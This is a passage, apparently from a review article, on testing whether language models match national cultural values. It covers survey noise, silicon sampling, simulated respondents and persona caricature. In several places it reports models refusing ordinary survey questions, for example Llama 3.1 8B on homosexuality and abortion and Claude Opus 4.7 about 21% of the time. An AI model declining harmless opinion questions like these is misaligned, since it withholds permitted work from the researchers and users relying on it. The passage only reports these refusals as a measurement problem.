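Refusals left 117 usable pairs of model and question, and the ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of them (42%). It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o mini and one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's ratios are lower bounds because its developer provides no way to set the seed, and Nguyen and Ahmad recorded its variation across seeds as zero.

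Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately add *a* and *b* to get an upper bound on the noise. If *a* and *b* are independent, the sum overstates the noise, because independent sources of variation combine as √(*a*² + *b*²). For Qwen2.5-7B on national pride, *a* is 0.48, *b* is 0.50 and *c* is 0.70, so the sum gives a ratio of 1.40, while the square root gives 0.99, just under the threshold. Applying the square root to their full table leaves fewer pairs above 1, but the number is still substantial, at about 37 pairs, or 32%.

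The choice of signal matters more, because *c* measures how much models differ from each other. The ratio therefore shows whether a survey can tell one model from another, not whether it can tell Sweden from Jordan. If all twelve models reliably gave a typically Swedish answer, *c* would be close to zero and even slight noise would fail the test. A question can also pass when a model's answers are unstable. Models disagreed widely about whether homosexuality is justifiable, so the median ratio on that question was a comfortable 0.57. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, though the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 on the ten-point scale. To judge cultural alignment, a researcher would need to compare the noise with the spread between countries.

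The ratio also describes single answers, and an average over many wordings is steadier. But averaging doesn't help when a change in the prompt pushes all the answers the same way, as a change in tone can. Nguyen and Ahmad found Mistral-7B's shift of 2.4 map units even after averaging ten wordings within each tone. That shift is about as large as the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in Tao and colleagues' study. Mistral-7B is an extreme case, and missing answers may have contributed to its shift, since it gave a usable answer about the importance of God to only 18 of 30 prompts.

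The way software picks words from a model's predictions can change the survey result. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models. When Mistral-7B reasoned before answering and the software drew words at random according to their probability, the mean squared difference between its answers and Americans' was 0.022, similar to that between two Western countries. When the software always took the most probable word, the difference was 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

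Some models cannot be placed on the cultural map because it requires answers to all ten questions and they refuse some of them. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Rewording a question to avoid refusals may change what the question measures.

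### Whether country is the right grouping

Even a precise position on the map would only show which country's average an AI resembles. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked whether country explains whose answers are close to an AI's. They compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. Each model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers scored how close each respondent was to the model's most frequent answer, from 0 to 1.

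Country mattered more than any other single characteristic. Swedes were on average 0.09 closer to the models than Bulgarians. The largest gap within any other characteristic was 0.051, which separated Protestants from Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People with more education and more comfortable incomes were also closer to the models.

Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give every country a similar social make-up, in case Bulgarians were further away only because fewer of them are, say, rich or highly educated. The gaps between countries barely shrank.

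Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. Adding 15 social characteristics raised this to between 28% and 43%, so most of the variation remained unexplained. For most models, country explained much less of the variation on 21 items about abstract personal values than on the full set of questions, which included opinions on climate change and the European Union.

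Country is therefore a reasonable grouping for some purposes, but a test that uses only national averages won't show that an assistant fits a country's Protestants better than its Muslims. Whether the same balance holds outside Europe is unknown.

The scores are less useful for ranking the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.745, but it also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never more than half the scale away from any other answer. Wightman and colleagues didn't vary the wording of their questions, but some answers changed even when the same question was repeated. DeepSeek V4 departed from its most frequent answer about 25% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Recent models also still refuse to answer some questions, with Claude Opus 4.7 refusing about 21% of the time and DeepSeek V4 about 1%.

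### The Western lean and the exact coordinates

The broad Western lean has been consistent across these studies. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including those from Chinese developers, were in its self-expression half. Eren and colleagues had five open models, including Llama 4 and GPT-OSS, answer the same ten items in the roles of people in 234 occupations. The models gave more secular answers as accountants and cybersecurity analysts and more traditional ones in religious occupations, but the answers stayed mostly in a Western-leaning region. The lean also appears outside questionnaires. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey benchmark across the ten countries.

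The Western lean is mostly a preference for self-expression, the only axis on which it is consistent. On the axis from traditional to secular-rational values, Nguyen and Ahmad's models ranged from −1.72 (GPT-4o mini) to 3.96 (Qwen2.5-3B). The cause of the lean is unsettled. Most of these studies used only English prompts, which might explain it, but Sukiennik and colleagues used 20 languages and still found that Chinese models matched the United States better than China.

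Exact coordinates are much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad placed GPT-4o 0.45 units from the reference position they took from Tao and colleagues. That is close enough to confirm the region, but larger than the difference between GPT-4o's distances to Finland (0.20) and Switzerland (0.45) in the original study. The survey is therefore not precise enough to identify the country a model most resembles.

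Comparisons between models may be more robust. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on the map's two axes, using scenarios with two legitimate courses of action. Changes in role, topic, language and sampling temperature (how random the output is) moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. A developer could use such a ranking to choose the less individualist of two assistants, but not to tell whether either one fits Nigerians, because the ranking only compares models with each other.

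## Simulated survey respondents compared with real ones

Simulated respondents can show whether an assistant is culturally aligned with Nigerians only if they answer as real Nigerians would. A simulated sample may match real respondents' average answer, the split of opinion on each question, or the way one person's answers to different questions relate to each other. Researchers have repeatedly found samples that match in one of these ways but not another.

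### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers aren't a representative sample of any electorate. Argyle and colleagues therefore took the mix of people from a real survey, the American National Election Studies (ANES), and used the model only to work out how each person would vote:

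P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

Here V is a vote and B is a backstory, a first-person description of a real respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party, church attendance and other traits. The survey provides P(B), the share of people with each backstory. GPT-3 provides P(V | B), the probability that a person with that backstory voted for a given candidate. The researchers took this probability from how GPT-3 completed sentences such as "In 2016, I voted for".

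| Election | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Republican vote, real respondents | GPT-3 agrees with the matched person | Same, independents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have copied the 2020 result. But its largest error was also for 2020, at six percentage points, which is enough to change the outcome of a close election.

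Much of the agreement with individual voters probably comes from the backstories, which stated the person's party. GPT-3 chose the right candidate for 97% of strong partisans but did little better than chance for independents. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. Still, nothing in a persona made of a country, an age and a religion predicts an answer about family duty as strongly as party membership predicts a vote.

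Argyle and colleagues tested for algorithmic fidelity, which they define as how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human groups. They propose four criteria for it. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Readers should be able to infer the persona the model was given from its answers. The answers should follow naturally from that persona. The relationships between attitudes, characteristics and behaviour should be the same as in human data.

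To test the first two criteria, the study had GPT-3 list four words describing Democrats or Republicans, as real people had done in an earlier survey. Evaluators judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. For the fourth criterion, GPT-3 received a person's answers to eleven questions and predicted the twelfth. The strength of the links between answers differed from the human data by 0.026 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, though links that were too strong could offset links that were too weak in that average.

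Stereotyped responses can meet the first three criteria. If every simulated Republican wrote the same plausible list, for example, readers could easily guess the writer's party. Only the fourth criterion compares the structure of a simulated population with that of a real one, and Argyle and colleagues set no threshold for it. They recommend repeated tests with different data, measures and groups, and their own evidence covers only American politics.

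### Right averages, wrong relationships

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ran a similar test with ChatGPT. They had its personas rate 11 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and compared the ratings with those in the ANES. Every simulated average lay within one standard deviation of the real one. This standard is loose because a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical individual lies from the average, but most of the simulated averages were close to the real ones.

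But the simulated ratings varied less than the real ones, and regressions on them often gave significantly different results. A regression might estimate how much warmer older people feel towards a group than younger people with the same education and income.

Simulated respondents can match a population's average answer and still misrepresent the difference between young and old people. Suppose that young people rate a group at 70, old people rate it at 30, and there are equal numbers of each, so the average is 50. The simulated average would also be 50 if young and old both answered 50, which would erase the age difference, or if they answered 90 and 10, which would double it. A developer who used either simulation to check whether an assistant suits a country's older people would get the wrong answer.

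### Predicting individual answers

Park and colleagues' interview-based agents are the best-known success in predicting individuals. They scored 85% relative to people's own consistency, which is the share of answers that an agent got right divided by the share that the participant repeated two weeks later. For example, if participants repeat 80% of their answers and the agents match 68%, the score is 68/80, or 85%.

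The correction is reasonable, because no model can be expected to predict an answer that the person wouldn't give twice. But it also raises the score of an agent that knows nothing about the person. Suppose 60% of people give the most common answer to each question. An agent that always gave that answer would score 60/80, or 75%. A score of 85% is therefore more impressive the more divided people were on the questions.

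Simulations do much worse when measured by correlation, which gives no credit for giving common answers. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, Peng and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies with "digital twins", simulations built from detailed data about particular people. The twins' answers correlated with those people's real answers at only about 0.2.

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both a model's accuracy and the accuracy of guessing the majority answer. It uses a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the January 2024 elections. The models received five of a person's demographic characteristics and their answers to 28 questions, then predicted their answers to 14 others.

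| Method | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on about 960 people's answers | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues stress that Qwen3.5 reached about 90% of the accuracy of a random forest, a standard machine-learning method. But always guessing the most common answer reaches 80% of the random forest's accuracy. Qwen3.5 beat that guess by 5.5 percentage points and the random forest beat it by 11.7, so the language model achieved a little under half of the random forest's gain. The prompt also helped Qwen3.5 by including the share of the population that gave each answer, information that a developer who wants to replace a survey wouldn't have.

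Predicting a person's answers from demographics alone was barely more accurate than always guessing the majority answer. The useful information was in the person's other answers, which most personas in cultural alignment tests don't include.

The models did worst on the issue most specific to Taiwan, whether it should be independent or unify with China. They correctly predicted people's positions on a scale from 0 (independence) to 10 (unification) 23.3% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for the random forest. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models give noncommittal answers on such a sensitive topic. But that should push answers towards the middle of the scale, and the answers from gpt-oss and Qwen3.5 were more spread out than the real ones. The models may have learned less about how Taiwanese people's views on sovereignty relate to their other views.

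### Matching the split of opinion

A simulator that is good at predicting individuals can be bad at reproducing a population. Suppose 70% of people with a certain profile would answer "yes" to a question. A simulator that predicts "yes" for all of them is right 70% of the time, but its sample contains no "no" answers. If it outputs "yes" at random 70% of the time, its sample has the right split, but it matches individuals only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time.

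In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026), four language models answered questions about AI in the role of respondents to a 2024 European Union survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individuals, but its answers had only 38% to 54% of the real spread, measured by standard deviation. GPT-4.1 mini had larger errors but kept 79% to 85% of the spread. Conventional statistical models trained on the real answers predicted individuals best of all, but kept only about half of the spread. Some of the lost variety therefore comes from making the best guess about each person, although post-training may add to it.

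For a persona survey, the split matters more than the individuals. An early benchmark for it was GlobalOpinionQA, with which Durmus and colleagues compared a model's answers with those of people in more than 60 countries, question by question. It is now one of 20 datasets in a larger benchmark by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, which covers participants from over 130 countries and tasks from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. The score is

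S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where TVD is total variation distance, P is the real split of answers, Q is the model's prediction, and U is an even split between all the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a model that can do no better than an even split scores 0.

In the earlier example about national pride, the real group split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, which is 0.30 away from an even split. Simulation A, at a distance of 0.20, would score 33. Simulation C, which had exactly the right average, would score −50. (In the benchmark itself, the distance to an even split is an average over each dataset, so that evenly divided questions don't cause a division by zero.)

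The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. GPT-4.1 scored 34.55, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Scores rose with model size and, among eight models, correlated at 0.94 with a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. Today's best models are well ahead of all 45, so they would probably score higher. More reasoning before answering didn't help, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.46 with a reasoning budget.

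Hu and colleagues asked the chat models to state percentages for the whole group, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%", rather than play people one at a time. Wedgwood and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 that a model's answers when it plays a group member can leave out information it has about the group, so a silicon sample from the same model could score lower than its group percentages. The chat models in Hu and colleagues' study did worse at predicting what people choose in risky gambles and moral dilemmas than at predicting the attitudes people report in surveys.

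### Links between answers

A simulation can match the real split on every survey question and still be wrong about which answers go together. For example, half the people in a country might accept both divorce and abortion while the other half accept neither. If the simulation reproduces the 50–50 split on each question but simulated people's answers to the two are unrelated, half of them will accept one and reject the other, which nobody in the real country does.

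In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated groups reproduce the links between real groups' answers to different questions. If groups that value family more also value authority more, for example, the simulated groups should show the same link. The researchers used ten groups from the WVS, including Germans, Latin Americans, women and conservatives. They calculated each group's average answer to each of 175 questions, then measured how closely the averages for every pair of questions rose and fell together across the groups. They then correlated the simulated links with the real ones.

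Two random halves of the real data agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999. Personas played by Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.158. OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3-mini with extra training on Reddit posts by members of each group, scored 0.090. For eight of the ten groups, however, OpinionGPT matched the real split of answers more closely than the personas did. A developer who compared only the splits would therefore have chosen OpinionGPT, even though it reproduced the links less accurately.

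A low score on this test is informative, but a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) proved in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a group doesn't change the score. Shuffling keeps the group averages the same but gives each member a random mixture of other people's views. When they generated artificial Americans whose answers were unrelated within each group, the links scored 0.994 out of a possible 0.995.

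Reproducing the links between individuals' answers is a harder test. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. A single score combined six properties of the data, including the spread of answers, the correlations and the differences between demographic groups. The best model scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

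A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical method, scored 0.82. It generates all of an artificial respondent's answers jointly, so that each question has the right split of answers and each pair of questions has roughly the right correlation. It doesn't process language, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted it to employees other than the 100 it was compared with. So if a developer already has a few hundred real respondents, a language model may add little on the questions those people answered. The language model may do better on questions they haven't been asked, because a copula can't generate answers to those.

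The errors also affected analyses of the simulated data. The simulated employees' answers supported four of seven indirect effects that were absent in the real data. In an indirect effect, one variable affects another through a third, as when attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. A statistical model trained on simulated employees also predicted real ones less accurately than assuming that everyone is average.

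The most recent evidence on cultural values comes from Singapore. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, had GPT-5.4 play each of the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey and answer 27 questions on immigration and ethics, 30 times per person. The averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions varied less than the real ones. The researchers also mapped each group's opinions, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to give both. The simulated Singaporeans' map looked little like the real one.

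Lam and colleagues also compared giving the whole questionnaire at once with giving it in small batches. GPT-5.4 was at least as accurate when it answered everything at once, and it used 64% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for), which made this method cheaper. Neither method fixed the links.

The problem extends to cultural tastes, such as taste in music. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate which of 17 kinds of music 9,249 Americans liked. The simulated respondents liked more kinds than the real ones did, and the models distorted the links between tastes.

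### Whole respondents

Kumagae and Kaneko's own measure, published in October 2026, compares people instead of questions. It calculates the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated person, where distance is the average difference between their answers to 100 questions.

Real people also differ from each other, so some distance is normal. The researchers therefore divide by the distance between real people:

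respondent coverage gap = *d*(real → simulated) / *d*(real → other real)

Each *d* is a 95th percentile, meaning that 95% of real people have a neighbour at least that close. If *d* is 0.36 for simulated neighbours and 0.30 for real ones, the gap is 1.2. A gap of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second sample of real people would. Kumagae and Kaneko got 1.001 when they tested a second real sample. Because the measure depends on the most isolated people, it is sensitive to those who hold unusual combinations of views.

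The researchers tested six models using American respondents to the World Values Survey. They compared 100 simulated people with 100 real ones who shared characteristics such as age and sex. The second column of results shows the gap after the researchers changed just enough simulated answers to give every question the correct split.

| Source of the respondents | Coverage gap | Gap after correcting each question's split |
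|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 |
| Independent draws from the real splits | 1.158 | |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | |

All six language models did worse than independent draws, which give each artificial person a random answer to every question, in the right proportions but with no connection between answers. The comparison favors the independent draws, because the researchers fitted them and the copula to the same real people used in the comparison, while the language models were not given the proportions.

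The corrected figures are a fairer comparison because they give every method the right proportions. All six models then beat independent draws, so they capture something about which opinions go together, but they still fall well short of the copula. The copula's advantage may come partly from being fitted to the same people, but in the Lithuanian study a copula fitted to other people also kept up with the best model.

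The models erred in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B's simulated Americans were closer to real ones than real people are to each other, because they clustered around typical sets of answers. As a result, no simulated respondent closely resembled the less typical real people. On the ANES, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b instead produced some respondents unlike anyone in the real sample.

Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the gap for the three models tested was still between 1.09 and 1.13, while independent draws had reached 1.00. Showing a model all the answers it had already given as the same simulated person, instead of at most three, helped more. This reduced the gap for every model on both surveys and brought Gemma 4 12B's gap below that of independent draws on the WVS. GPT-5.4 also did better than GPT-5.4 nano.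 But no model, including the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat the copula under any setting.

### Answers that follow the persona too closely

A likely reason for these gaps is that a persona determines a simulated person's answers much more than the same characteristics determine a real person's. *Answering the persona, not the person* (November 2026) measured this using 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each received a respondent's country, nine facts about their life and their answers to 21 questions about personal values, then answered 15 questions on trust, immigration, religion and other topics.

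The researchers predicted the real and the simulated answers from the same characteristics. They then split the variance of the answers into the part that the persona explains and the remainder, on a scale where the variance of the real answers is 1.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remainder | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
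| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Among real people, four-fifths of the variation is between people who share the same persona. The simulations lose most of this variation, and the persona explains about two to three times as much variation as it does among real people. Comparing only total variation would miss much of this difference, especially for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose total is fairly close to 1, the total for real people.

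Some of the human remainder is noise, since people misread questions or answer carelessly. But the difference persisted even when the researchers assumed that half of the variation in real answers was noise. Asking a model the same question again doesn't make up the difference either. When GPT-5-mini answered three times as each of 1,000 people, the variation among its repeated answers was only 12% of the human remainder.

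The simulated answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the answers expected from someone with the same profile, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answers. Real people's answers correlated less strongly with the expected answers, at 0.44.

### Countries and minorities

Cultural alignment tests compare countries, so it matters whether simulated countries differ in the way real ones do. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues correlated the simulated averages for the 27 EU member states with the real ones. For general attitudes to AI, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.58 for Grok 4.1 Fast and 0.48 for GPT-4.1 mini. For specific uses at work, such as recruitment or monitoring, the correlation was 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell to about 0.19 for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini.

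These correlations measure only whether the countries are in roughly the right order, so they can miss answers that are too positive or too negative overall. On uses at work, all four models simulated Europeans as more negative than real Europeans, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4. An assistant that was equally negative would seem to fit Europe well if it were compared with these simulated respondents.

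The simulated people's profiles also came from real respondents and included political interest, internet use and trust in institutions, so the prompts already contained some of the differences between countries. A developer without a survey would lack this advantage. But a country's name also carries information of its own. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites C. Wang's analysis of the European Social Survey, in which adding the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52 but did not improve predictions of individuals.

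The same review describes a study beyond Europe, in which Chen and colleagues compared language models with 67,201 people in 74 countries. The models reproduced most of the differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

Within countries, models tend to be least accurate about the people a cultural test most needs to represent. When Hu and colleagues asked models about a specific group instead of the whole population, scores fell by 1.24 points for groups defined by gender and by 9.91 points for groups defined by how religious people are. They chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the typical loss is probably smaller. But religion is central to the cultural map, and a simulator that is inaccurate for devout people will also be inaccurate for countries where most people are devout.

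Lam and colleagues describe an earlier study in Singapore by Tan and co-authors, which found that personas were more accurate if they were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much less accurate if they were Malay and aged 35 to 44. About three-quarters of Singaporeans are Chinese, so a simulation could look accurate for the country as a whole while being inaccurate for Malays, the largest minority.

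More detailed personas don't reliably solve this. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 2 13B and Qwen3-4B up to eight characteristics of each American respondent in the WVS. These personas brought no clear overall improvement over using none, and they distorted the answers of underrepresented groups the most. Both models are small and one dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for larger or newer models, but it is a reason to check each group separately.

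### What each test design needs to match

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that researchers should validate a simulated sample for its intended use rather than give it a single overall score. A high score for matching individuals, like that of Park and colleagues' agents, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test of cultural alignment.

In a persona survey, the split of answers to each question should match that of real respondents within each group the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. If the survey is only used to find a position on the cultural map, accurate national averages are enough.

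A simulated-user test needs users with realistic combinations of values, because each user brings several values into the same conversation. An eldest child in Nigeria might feel bound to support ageing parents and also believe that sons and daughters share that duty equally. If the simulator produces only users who are traditional about everything or modern about everything, the assistant never has to advise someone like this. The respondent coverage gap comes closest to measuring this problem, but it covers only survey answers, not how people talk to an assistant.

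A simulated society whose members interact needs the right people and the right links between their opinions, since these determine who finds allies. Suppose a real population splits 50–50 on each of two issues, and the two opinions are unrelated. Two people chosen at random then disagree on both issues a quarter of the time. If the simulator ties the opinions together, so that everyone belongs to one of two camps, they disagree on both half of the time. The simulated society would start out far more polarised than the real one, even though its split on each question matched the real split.

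## Flattening and caricature of cultural groups

A simulator that sorts a population into two camps makes the people within each camp too alike and the camps too different from each other. The first error is flattening within groups, and the second is caricature, the exaggeration of a group's distinguishing traits. Both errors can occur in simulations of countries too. Groups can also differ too little, which is flattening between groups.

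The errors can hide each other. In a hypothetical survey, people in two countries of equal size rate from 1 to 10 how far adult children should put their parents' wishes before their own.

| | Average, country A | Average, country B | Variance within each country | Variance between countries | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Simulation | 3 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

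The simulation gets the overall average and total variance right, so a researcher who pooled the two countries would find no error. But the two countries' answers barely overlap in the simulation. If the answers in each country roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from country A gives a higher answer than a random person from country B about 24% of the time in reality and 0.2% of the time in the simulation. An assistant that assumed every user from country B puts parents first would suit the simulated users but often be wrong about real ones.

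### Caricature in what a persona writes

How a persona talks matters in a simulated-user test, but answers on a scale don't show it. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced a measure of caricature for open-ended text. The paper defines a caricature as a portrayal that is recognisable as its subject (individuation) and exaggerates the subject's defining features at the expense of the topic.

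Suppose the persona is a nonbinary person and the topic is computers and electronics. GPT-4 first writes 100 forum comments for each of three prompts. One prompt names both the persona and the topic, another names the topic but says only that "a person" posted the comment, and the third names the persona but no topic.

The individuation test compares the first two sets. Software turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A classifier then trains on 80% of the comments to tell the nonbinary person's comments from the unspecified person's, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% is the score. If it does no better than guessing, the persona has made no detectable difference, so the comments can't be a caricature.

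To measure exaggeration, the researchers find the words that distinguish comments with only a persona from comments with only a topic. They represent each word by the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average of the topic words from the average of the persona words gives a direction, the persona-topic axis. They then calculate how closely each set of comments points along it:

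exaggeration = (*c*(both) − *c*(topic only)) / (*c*(persona only) − *c*(topic only))

Here *c* is the average cosine similarity between a set of comments and the axis. If *c* is −0.2 for the comments with only a topic, 0.3 for those with only a persona and 0.1 for those with both, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses computers as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that it writes as it would if given no topic.

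Cheng and colleagues tested 15 personas, including the neutral "person", in a forum and in an interview. The classifier could recognise every specific persona, with average accuracy above 95% in the interviews. In the forum, the most exaggerated personas were nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative people. The top five in the interviews were the same, except that 80-year-olds replaced Black people. Men and women were among the least exaggerated. General, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and finance produced the most caricature, which decreased as topics became more specific. A simulated Malaysian who asks about "weddings" is therefore more likely to be a caricature than one who needs space in a particular hotel for a tea ceremony.

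The measure is easy to use because it needs no human text, but it compares GPT-4's personas only with GPT-4's own defaults. Real nonbinary people may mention their identity more often than others do when they write about health, and the score can't show at what point a persona exaggerates this. The measure also misses some stereotypes. For example, one simulated woman, given no topic, wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner, yet the simulated women had low scores.

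*Shachi* (2025), a framework for building simulations from language agents, later reused the measure, including the forum test as a benchmark task and reproducing it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) asked which parts of a persona cause the exaggeration. They built personas from respondents to an American election survey and ran them on four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The personas said "You love" any politician or group the respondent had rated 90 or more out of 100, and "You hate" any rated 10 or less.

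These personas were already polarised when they answered a questionnaire alone. On a simulated social network, they split almost completely by party. When the researchers removed party, past vote and the statements about love and hate from the personas, but kept ideology and the issues each person cared about, ties across party lines approached the levels in two studies of real Twitter users. Adding non-political interests to the full persona didn't reduce the split.

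Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is salience. A survey asks people for a position even on things they rarely think about, and a persona turns each position into a standing instruction. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, but it would apply equally to personas built from the WVS. A Nigerian who told an interviewer that God is very important may not mention God when asked about a job offer, while a persona with that line in its prompt quite possibly will.

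### Whose view of the group a persona expresses

Testing whether personas resemble the people they describe requires text from those people. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares free-text answers from 3,200 participants in the United States with answers collected in mid-2023 from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B. The participants covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability.

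They expected two errors. The first is that a model told to speak as a blind person may reproduce what sighted people imagine, because online text rarely states who wrote it and a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from a sighted writer. The second error is a lack of variety, which they attribute to the training objective, as Wu and colleagues do.

To test for the first error, they collected answers from members of each group and outsiders' imitations of them. They then used six similarity measures to see which of the two each model's answers resembled more. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per group on the question of what it is like to belong to the group in America today. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political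 questions, the effect was strongest for nonbinary people (32 of 48 comparisons) and also appeared for people with impaired vision, Generation Z and women. It did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword one more positively.

When GPT-4 was prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer included "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The result for White people also fits the explanation, since White Americans seldom mention being White, and other people may mention it more often. But most of the 16 identities didn't show the effect consistently, so it doesn't apply to personas in general.

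Wang and colleagues didn't test nationalities, but their explanation suggests that an English prompt saying "You are Japanese" could lead a model to reproduce a foreigner's idea of Japan, because people in Japan mostly write in Japanese and have little reason to mention their nationality. A developer could test this by asking Japanese people a set of questions, asking Americans to answer as they imagine Japanese people would, and checking which group's answers are closer to the model's.

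The evidence for the second error, flattening, was more uniform. The researchers measured variety by the share of unusual word sequences, the average distance between the embeddings of two answers, the total variance of the embeddings, and the number of options on a five-point scale that the answers covered. Nearly every model's answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure, for nearly every identity. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo typically covered only three of the five options. Simulated nonbinary people tended to complain that others ignored their pronouns, while real nonbinary people also described using several sets of pronouns or having to prove that they "qualify".

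The finding is more convincing than the claim that the training objective explains it, since predicting text rewards a model for matching the distribution of a group's answers. Wang and colleagues included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored because its training data left out moralising answers, but its answers also lacked variety. It had still learned from examples of how an assistant answers, which may be enough to reduce variety.

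One remedy tested was replacing an identity label with a name, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man". This often brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of real Black people, though not for Black men on Llama 2, and it did less for White personas. A second remedy, raising the sampling temperature, failed. At 1.4, GPT-4's text became incoherent, and only the count of unusual word sequences reached the human level.

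Some developers use personas only to collect a wide range of reactions to a product. Wang and colleagues found that developers didn't need demographic identities for this. Random personas built from details such as a pet's name and a favourite meal usually produced the widest range of answers.

### Differences between countries

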